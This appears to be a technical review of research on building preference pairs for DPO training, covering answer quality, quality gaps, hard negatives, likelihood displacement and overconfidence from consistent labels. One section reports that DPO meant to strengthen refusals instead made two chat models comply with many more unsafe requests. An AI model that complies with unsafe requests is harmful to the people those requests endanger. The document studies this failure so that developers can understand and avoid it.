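Developers building preference pairs must decide how good the chosen answer should be, how bad the rejected one should be, and whose mistakes to reject. Published findings on these choices seem to conflict. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the gap between the two answers matters most, so a model can learn from two poor answers if one is clearly better. Developers who reject the model's own mistakes, as SPIN does, assume that these are the most useful ones. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested that assumption on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that smaller models' mistakes worked better.

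### The target that the loss sets

Pan and colleagues begin their argument with a theorem about which model minimises the DPO loss on a given dataset. Their proof uses functional derivatives, but comparing two answers at a time gives the same result.

Fix a prompt q. Let π_c(y) be the share of its pairs in which y is the chosen answer, and π_r(y) the share in which y is the rejected one, and assume that the two sides are independent draws. For any two answers a and b, the data then contain "a over b" with frequency π_c(a)π_r(b) and "b over a" with frequency π_c(b)π_r(a). The loss on these pairs depends only on the margin between a and b. It is lowest when σ(β · margin) equals the share of them that prefer a, which gives

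$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right] = \log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}$$

Both sides of this equation consist of a term for a minus the same term for b, so a single model can satisfy it for all answers at once:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid q)}{\pi_r(y \mid q)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

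The best model is the reference model (π_ref) with each answer reweighted by the ratio of its frequency among chosen answers (π_c) to its frequency among rejected answers (π_r). If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 1, π_r and π_ref cancel, leaving π_c. SFT on the chosen answers has the same target, because its average loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. When β is 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power and the target overshoots π_c, as it did for SPIN.

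In the next table, β is 1 and the reference model gives a right answer 40% of the time, a near miss 40% and nonsense 20%. Each cell lists the shares in that order.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 (as the reference model) | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.40 (more nonsense) | 0.84 / 0.15 / 0.01 |
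| 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.55 / 0.05 (more near misses) | 0.87 / 0.06 / 0.08 |
| 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 (as the reference model) | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 |

Changing the kind of mistake in the rejected answers barely changes the right answer's probability, whereas worse chosen answers cut it almost in half. Pan and colleagues make the same point with a sketch of two curves. But the formula is symmetric in the two sides, so halving an answer's share among the rejected answers has the same effect as doubling its share among the chosen ones. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the chosen side matters more.

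It also explains little about pairs from an accurate answer key. If every chosen answer is right and every rejected answer is wrong, the ratio is infinite for right answers and zero for wrong ones. The loss can then keep falling as the margin grows, whichever mistakes the developer picked. Any difference between the effects of different kinds of mistakes must come from the path training takes and how the network generalises.

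Pan and colleagues also consider fixed chosen answers with rejected answers sampled from the current model throughout training. The average push from the rejected side is then zero at first:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

With a small β, each pair keeps a weight of about one half, so the remaining gradient is roughly the SFT gradient plus a mild pull towards the reference model. In the experiments, DPO of this kind and further SFT on the same chosen answers gave similar results. DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, by at most 1.8 points.

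This cancellation happens only with unfiltered samples. If a program keeps only the wrong ones, the average becomes the gradient of log P(wrong), where P(wrong) is the model's total probability of giving a wrong answer. Rejecting those samples makes wrong answers as a group less likely. By this reasoning, own-error pairs should teach a model something that SFT on the chosen answers doesn't.

### Changing one side at a time

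For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and collected five answers to each, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They held one side of the pairs fixed and varied the other. The win rate below comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare chat answers with a baseline's and corrects for length. All scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

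| Chosen / rejected | Win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |

Varying the chosen answer changed the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 points for the rejected answer. On GSM8K math problems, varying either one changed the score by 1.8 points, so the chosen answer's larger effect is mainly on chat quality.

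A better chosen answer also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers when the rejected answer stays the same. To separate the effect of quality from that of the gap, the researchers built further sets of pairs in which they controlled both. Quality and gap are measured in the reward model's units, where a higher score means a better answer.

| Average quality of chosen answer | Average gap | Win rate | GSM8K |
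|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 78.0 |

In the table, the win rate rises and falls with the quality of the chosen answer. When the chosen answers stayed the same, more than tripling the gap, from 1.34 to 4.51, added only 0.8 points. This is the best evidence for Pan and colleagues' view, though the quality scores came from a model trained to judge chat answers and the win rates came from another model's judgments of chat answers.

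### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues start from a case the theorem doesn't cover, where the model already does better than both answers in the pair. In their simplest experiment, an answer is better if it has more bold headings. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which normally writes 5.9 bold headings per answer, on answers with fewer.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings afterwards |
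|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT brought the model's number of headings down towards the number in its training examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two pushed it far higher, until almost every word was a heading. No training answer had more than three headings, so the formula above sets no target for an answer with 80. The model learned from the pairs to add headings, but not when to stop. The lack of a limit is harmless when "better" means more accurate, but not when it means more headings.

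Geng and colleagues ran a second experiment on ordinary answers from UltraFeedback. They removed every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained that model and its 8-billion-parameter relative on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average score over eight tests from 57.8 to 54.0 for the smaller model and from 63.9 to 56.1 for the larger one. DPO on the pairs raised the original averages slightly, to 59.0 and 64.5.

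The most practical result concerns Tülu 3. Its developers built their preference data from 271,000 prompts, answers by large models, and scores from GPT-4o, which alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but always used Qwen 2.5's 3-billion-parameter model for the chosen answer and its 1.5-billion-parameter model for the rejected one, without a judge to score them. Both datasets were used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model Pan and colleagues started from. The columns after the first give the average over eleven tests, then scores for following precise instructions (IFEval) and for competition mathematics (MATH).

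| Model | Average | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 44.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| + DPO on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
| + DPO on the Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

Training on the pairs that cost less to produce worked as well as training on the more expensive ones. In mathematics, the chosen answers weren't weak, since the 3B model that wrote them scored twice as high as the model it helped to train. The improvement in following instructions is clearer evidence that weak answers can help, because the trained model was already better than both generators at that task.

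Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen model sizes. Performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered up to roughly the trained model's own level, and little beyond that. Two datasets, which paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model, made the trained model worse. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, training it to make the rejected one less likely harms it.

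The idea also applies to reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, had a 4-billion-parameter model solve 3,500 mathematics problems and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four kinds of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Right over wrong did best, but the answer key accounted for at most about one percentage point of the gain. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns from the quality of the reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because pairs that preferred wrong solutions to right ones also helped. Part of the gain probably comes from something all four sets share, such as practice on another model's solutions.

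Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from pairs ranked by model size. They took a dataset of answers by many models, ranked by a judge, and regenerated the answers with Qwen3-4B as the chosen side and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. The judged data improved all six models they trained. The size-ranked data made three of them worse and did little for the others. Training on other generator pairs also gave much worse results than the judged data.

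Their explanation is that two fixed generators differ in habits as well as in quality. If one side shows some feature with probability p and the other with probability p′, guessing the chosen answer from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p - p'|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, favouring bullet points is enough to rank 75% of the pairs correctly. More data of the same kind won't change that. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% for the chosen answers in the judged data. A pair of OLMo models showed no such length difference, but a simple classifier could still separate their answers fairly well by formatting.

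The evidence that these habits caused the poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove them and retrain. When they drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of the four trained models improved. For Gemma 2 2B the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, though the judged data still gave much better results. The same caution applies to label-derived pairs in which the dataset supplies every chosen answer and the trained model supplies every rejected one, because each side again comes from a fixed source.

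### Whose mistakes to reject

Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of the rejected answer more strictly than the other studies. They first trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. They then ran DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen answer was always a GPT-4o solution that passed the unit tests. The rejected answer always failed at least one test, and they varied only its source.

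The next table shows the effect of different authors on 5,000 new problems, with four solutions sampled per problem. Each number is the difference in percentage points from a model given further SFT on the same chosen answers, so it measures what the rejected answers added.

| Author of the rejected programs | 7B trained | 14B trained | 32B trained | 72B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +2.2 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
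| 7B, before imitating GPT-4o | −1.7 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| 14B, before imitating GPT-4o | – | −1.3 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| 32B, before imitating GPT-4o | – | – | −0.6 | +1.7 |
| 72B, before imitating GPT-4o | – | – | – | +0.9 |
| The trained model itself, just before DPO | −3.6 | −2.7 | −1.4 | +0.1 |

All 18 combinations in which a smaller model wrote the rejected answers, including several not shown, did better than pairs built from the trained model's own errors. Those own-error pairs, shown in the last row, mostly did worse than training with no rejected answers, which was unexpected given the gradient argument.

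The 7B row is the most informative because the same failed programs harmed the 7B model and helped the three larger ones. Their effect therefore depends on how they relate to the model being trained, not only on their length, their quality or errors in the unit tests.

Cai and colleagues also trained the 14B model on rejected programs mixed from two sources. When all of them came from the original 14B model, the trained model succeeded in 59.73% of sampled attempts. Its success rate rose to 61.58% when a quarter of them were replaced with mistakes by Llama-3.2-1B, 62.04% when half were, 62.67% when three quarters were, and 63.28% when all were. Replacing the first quarter produced more than half of the gain. Mathematics showed the same tendency with smaller differences. On MATH-500, the 14B model scored 80.9% when trained with its own mistakes and between 82.0% and 84.6% with those of smaller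 models.

Training the 14B model on pairs built from its own errors, instead of the 3B model's, mainly made it less consistent. It answered correctly in 58.2% of sampled attempts, compared with 62.6% after training on the 3B model's errors. But the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts was nearly the same, at 73.7% compared with 74.0%. The difference was also much smaller when each version gave its single most probable answer, with scores of 63.3% and 64.3%.

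### Near misses

Cai and colleagues explain the result by near misses. After imitating GPT-4o, a model's failed programs look much like GPT-4o's successful ones, so pairing them leaves little contrast. Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list:

- The chosen answer is `max(xs)`.
- A crude mistake is `min(xs)`, which returns the smallest number instead.
- A near miss is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative.

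Rejecting the crude mistake reinforces picking the maximum. In the near-miss pair, both responses pick the maximum, so that part cancels and the pair only discourages the extra zero. This comparison doesn't show which pair is more useful. A model that already picks the maximum might need the near-miss pair, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on the model.

Their control experiments give a better idea of what the rejected programs contribute. They replaced the programs with gibberish of equal length, or moved each program to a different problem, renaming its main function and checking that it still failed. In another version, they also shuffled the words and symbols of the moved programs.

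| Rejected answer | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (further SFT) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Program for another problem, shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Program for another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Failed program for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Between half and all of the gain over gibberish remained when the rejected program was unrelated to the problem. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't come from learning what was wrong with a particular solution, which is the usual reason for choosing rejected answers carefully.

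Near misses are probably also answers that the reference model finds likely, which may explain why they are poor choices. To test this, the researchers sampled eight failed programs per problem from each of five author models and selected either the less likely or the more likely ones, matched for length and share of tests passed. The less likely programs worked better for all five author models. When the 1.5B model wrote the programs, the 14B model reached 63.1% with the less likely ones and 61.9% with the more likely ones.

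Likelihood can explain only part of the difference between the models that wrote the rejected programs, though. The less likely programs selected from the original 14B model had the same average likelihood per token as programs selected at random from the 3B model, but training on them gave 59.9%, compared with 62.9% for the 3B programs. Something else about a model's own text makes it a poor choice for the rejected side of a pair. A model's mistakes may share so much with its correct solutions that making the mistakes less likely also makes the correct solutions less likely. This is a conjecture, but it would fit a model that can still solve the same problems but does so less often.

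### The case for hard negatives and moderate gaps

Other work favours rejected answers that are close to correct, often called hard negatives. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. An automatic checker scored each solution on six kinds of error, and solutions that were mostly sound but had a clear flaw became the rejected answers. In one problem, a customer buys discounted notebooks and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly computes the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20.

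These pairs raised the scores of a model already trained on worked solutions from 76.3% to 80.1% on GSM8K and from 65.2% to 67.1% on MATH. Random pairs of right and wrong solutions gave 77.1% and 64.1%. The two other models in the study showed the same pattern over several runs. However, Lu and colleagues changed both how the pairs were selected and how they were weighted, so the gain may not all come from near misses. Their weights favour solutions to which the model assigns low probability, which agrees with Cai and colleagues' result.

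Pan and colleagues also found some evidence for using the model's own answers. When they replaced 10% of their rejected answers with samples from the trained model, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen answers, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Increasing the share to 20% gave no further improvement.

Chat answers have no answer key, so pairs have to be chosen from a ranking, and the question is how far down to go. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model being trained and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven answers per prompt: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which gave 84 results.

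Pairs usually worked best when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean rather than at the very bottom. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the answers two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the best with the worst. Too small a gap lowered the win rate far more. It was 34.6% when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above. When the rejected answer was at the right level, raising the quality of the chosen answer kept helping, as Pan and colleagues would expect.

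Xiao and colleagues turn this into a simple rule of rejecting the worst of five samples and choosing the best of as many as the budget allows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7, so the exact position is probably less important than avoiding the extreme. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), which splits UltraFeedback by score gap, likewise reports slower learning and worse results from the pairs with the smallest gaps.

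### How the findings could fit together

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues trained the same model, but the chosen answers were better than the model's own in the first study and worse in the second. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best answers raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, so the model could learn a lot by imitating them. SFT on Geng and colleagues' weak answers made the model worse, so it could learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Plausibly, the gap between the two answers has to be large enough and the chosen answer about as good as the model's own, and increasing either beyond that point helps little. Pan and colleagues' gaps may all have been large enough already, but the two studies measured quality on scales that can't be converted into each other.

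One result from Geng and colleagues fits Pan and colleagues' account poorly. Training the same model on pairs that prefer a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's brought it to 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, almost equal to the 36.5% from Pan and colleagues' best pairs, although the 3B model itself scored only 17.8%. The prompts and training settings differed, but a high win rate evidently doesn't require excellent chosen answers.

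Length could explain some of the disagreement about pairs ranked by model size, since a larger model from the same family often writes longer answers and some tests score longer answers higher. But length can't explain Cai and colleagues' main result. Failed programs averaged 292 tokens from the 3B model and 305 from the original 14B model, yet their effects on the 14B model differed by three points.

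The starting model is a more likely reason why the studies disagree about using a model's own mistakes. Cai and colleagues' models had just learned to imitate the author of the chosen answers, which would make many of their mistakes near misses. Pang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues ran loops in which the model also wrote or corrected the chosen answers, and new samples replaced the old ones after each round. Cai and colleagues collected each model's mistakes only once. The gradient argument for using a model's own errors holds only while the samples match the model's current output, so fresh samples might have narrowed the difference, but Cai and colleagues didn't test this.

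Lu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues may disagree about hard negatives partly because they define them differently. Lu and colleagues mean solutions that are nearly right, whereas Cai and colleagues' evidence is against using solutions that the trained model itself is likely to write. A nearly right solution can still be unlikely to come from the trained model if another model wrote it. Lu and colleagues describe their candidates in one place as samples from the 1.5B model and in another as output from a 7B model. If the second description is correct, their result doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues' evidence.

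## How training can go wrong when every label is right

Training on preference pairs can make a model worse even when every chosen answer is right and every rejected answer is wrong. The DPO loss can fall steadily while the right answer becomes less likely. Because labels from an answer key are always consistent, training can also keep making the model more certain without making it more accurate.

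### The same loss for opposite outcomes

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and something else 30% of the time. The pair prefers the right answer to that wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training could lead to either of these outcomes:

| | Right answer | Rejected answer | Everything else | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
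| Before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Right answer gains | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
| Right answer loses | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

In the last row, the right answer's probability has halved, but the rejected answer's has fallen by a factor of 20. The margin is log 0.5 − log 0.05 = 2.30, and the loss is −log σ(0.23) = 0.585. In the row above, the right answer has become five times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, which gives the same margin and loss. But the SFT loss on the right answer would fall from 2.30 to 0.69 in that row and rise from 2.30 to 3.00 in the last row.

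Asadi and colleagues call the problem underspecified because the loss constrains only the ratio of the right answer's probability to the rejected answer's, not the size of either. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.10 to its maximum of 1 adds log(1/0.10) = 2.30 to the margin, while lowering the rejected answer's probability towards zero can add any amount.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if the model is flexible enough and no answer appears in two pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the model gives every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer any probability above zero. A model can meet that condition while putting almost all its probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a state, but doesn't rule it out.

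### Why the right answer can fall

If a model could adjust the score of each answer separately, a DPO step would never make the right answer less likely. Raising its score by a small amount g and lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount changes the logarithm of its probability by about

$$g\,(1 - \pi_c + \pi_r),$$

which is always positive. The fall must therefore come from parameters that the answers share.

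A language model computes a token's score as the inner product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. The next table shows one such step with the token vectors held fixed, using made-up vectors whose first coordinate roughly represents denial.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
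|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 1) | −4 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the margin between them, as intended. But "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model away from denial, and "Yes" gains most of the probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models and named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

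| Model | Pair | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, another spelling of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, other spellings of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
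| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe, other spellings of Sure |

The largest drop, in Llama's probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, is mostly harmless because the probability moved to lowercase "yes", which means the same thing. The smaller drop for "Sure over Yes" is worse because tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. Among label-derived pairs, "mild over moderate" probably resembles "No over Never" more than "Yes over No", though Razin and colleagues didn't test such labels.

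For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity that depends on the model:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

The score is calculated from H_c, the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in the chosen answer, and H_r, the same sum for the rejected answer. Researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' probability fell, and with the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Similarity of wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, didn't predict the fall.

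In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. This could matter for pairs built from a model's own errors, where a dataset's terse answer may be paired with the model's long, mistaken solution.

Fisch and colleagues studied a much simpler model, which ignores word order and picks each word independently. For example, such a model might have a vocabulary of six words and be trained to prefer "the dose is 5 mg" to "the dose is 50 mg". The sentences share four of their five words, so training only raises the score of "5" and lowers that of "50". The right sentence starts with a probability of 0.013%, like every other five-word string. Its probability rises to 0.017% and then falls, because making "5" more likely makes "the", "dose", "is" and "mg" less likely. Once the two scores have each moved by 3, the right sentence has a probability of 0.0002%, and "5 5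 5 5 5" has a probability of 40%. Real models take word order into account, but the example shows how training on a one-word difference can make the rest of the right answer less likely.

### Unlikely answers and missing alternatives

A chosen answer is more vulnerable when the model gives it a low probability. When only the rejected answer's score falls, the other answers share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. In the opening example, the right answer has 0.10 of the remaining 0.40, so it would receive a quarter of the freed probability. If it had started at 0.01 and the other remaining answers had totalled 0.39, it would receive a fortieth, and even a slight downward pull through shared parameters could outweigh that gain. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same pattern during training, where probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely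 and unlikely outputs are suppressed disproportionately.

Whether the correct answer becomes more likely also depends on how many alternatives are rejected. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the options A to D, and training gives a positive margin to all three pairs that prefer A, the correct answer, to a distractor. A must have become more likely, because if its probability had fallen, each distractor's would have fallen by an even larger factor, and the four could no longer add up to one. If only B is rejected, A can still become less likely, because the probability that A and B lose can go to C and D.

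Even with all three pairs, probability can shift to outputs such as a lower-case "a" or an opening "The". A developer can handle this by comparing only the probabilities of the four letters. That isn't possible with free text, because a thousand rejected solutions still leave countless others. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three answers where the pairs cover only two, and a model with the lowest possible loss can put nearly all its probability on the third. Repeated sampling helps. In the opening example, most of the next round's rejected answers would come from the answers that now have 92% of the probability.

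### Refusals that turned into compliance

Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues trained them to refuse such requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and had a judge model label each one as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on new requests.

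Both models initially refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Those pairs resemble "No over Never" and had higher similarity scores than pairs with only one refusal. Training only on pairs with two responses of the same kind also lowered the refusal rates.

This partly favors label-derived pairs, because a rule that makes pairs only when the labels differ would have left out the tied responses. Human annotators, by contrast, often rank two acceptable answers. But different labels don't guarantee that the model represents the answers differently, and near misses of the kind Cai and colleagues describe could still cause displacement.

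### How much the rejected side contributes

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected answer dominates training. They plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected answer's probability, π(y_r), is near zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's probability. The slope is proportional to 1/π(y_r) there, so it grows without limit as π(y_r) approaches zero.

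That slope overstates the imbalance. Training changes probabilities only through the network's parameters, and an unlikely answer's probability changes very little when its score changes, which offsets the slope. DPO gives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers equal weight throughout training. The more lasting asymmetry is that the chosen answer's log-probability cannot rise above zero, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit.

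Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the contributions of the chosen and rejected sides separately. They calculated whether each side's gradient at earlier checkpoints pointed towards the fully trained model's answers. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, most of the pull towards those answers came from the chosen side on prompts like those in training, and the rejected side showed no clear pull towards them. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected side first pulled against the final answers and later towards them, while the chosen side did the reverse. The rejected side therefore seems to have slowed early training rather than dominated it. The method doesn't measure whether the final answers were good.

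### Preferences that never disagree

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit is the margin at which σ(β · margin) equals 0.8. Solving for the margin gives the factor by which training should shift the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$e^{\text{margin}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p is the share who prefer the chosen answer.

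| Share preferring the chosen answer | Factor with β = 0.5 | Factor with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 2 |
| 95% | 361 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 9.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

A larger β is meant to keep the model closer to the reference model, and it does in the first three rows. In the last row, it has no effect on the target. Pairs labeled from an answer key always fall in that row, because labeling the same pair again would give the same preference.

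Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem and demonstrated it with a toy model that chooses among three actions. They trained it on one comparison for each pair of actions, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the winning action at every value of β they tried. They suggested that RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite.

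Human-annotated pairs also have this problem to some extent. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that many public datasets record only one judgment per pair, so an 80% preference appears in the data as 100% for one response or the other. But similar pairs probably conflict more often when humans annotate them than when a consistent rule does, for example because one annotator prefers a brief answer and another a detailed one. Because a network generalises across prompts, these conflicts can limit the margins.

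DPO can make a model overconfident even when preferences aren't fully one-sided. If a model can't tell apart a group of questions where A is right for 70% and B for the other 30%, SFT's target probability for A is 70%, which is perfectly calibrated. DPO, starting from even odds, has the same target when β is 1, but a smaller β raises it to 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. If SFT on the same labels has already taught the reference model the 70%, DPO counts that evidence again, and the target is 84% even at β = 1. If the model can tell the questions apart and memorise them, the log-odds have no finite target.

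Real training stops well short of these values, so we can't infer much about any particular model from their size. In Yao and colleagues' small tests, training on right-over-wrong pairs made calibration much worse on commonsense questions but better on the two other tasks.

### Protecting the chosen answer

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO. The most common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by α, as Pang and colleagues did. Parikh and colleagues instead alternated between SFT and DPO.

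Cho and colleagues object that the added term soon takes over. The total push on the chosen answer is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin}) + \alpha$$

With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the DPO gradient starts with a weight of 0.05, while the SFT gradient has a weight of 1. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but SFT's stays the same, so the model can drift far from the reference model and overfit. In the paper's plots, α values of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model too far from the reference.

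The objection depends on answer length, though, because Pang and colleagues divided the SFT term by the number of tokens. For a 200-token solution, α = 1 contributes 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial push with the same β. For a single letter, the division changes nothing, so the full imbalance remains. A weight that suits worked solutions may therefore be far too strong for option letters.

DPO-Positive, another method that Cho and colleagues examine, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. Their own alternative, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

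$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$$

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so pushing the rejected answer towards zero eventually stops reducing the loss. As long as the loss on a single pair keeps falling, the chosen answer keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, so with λ = 0.5 its probability can still halve.

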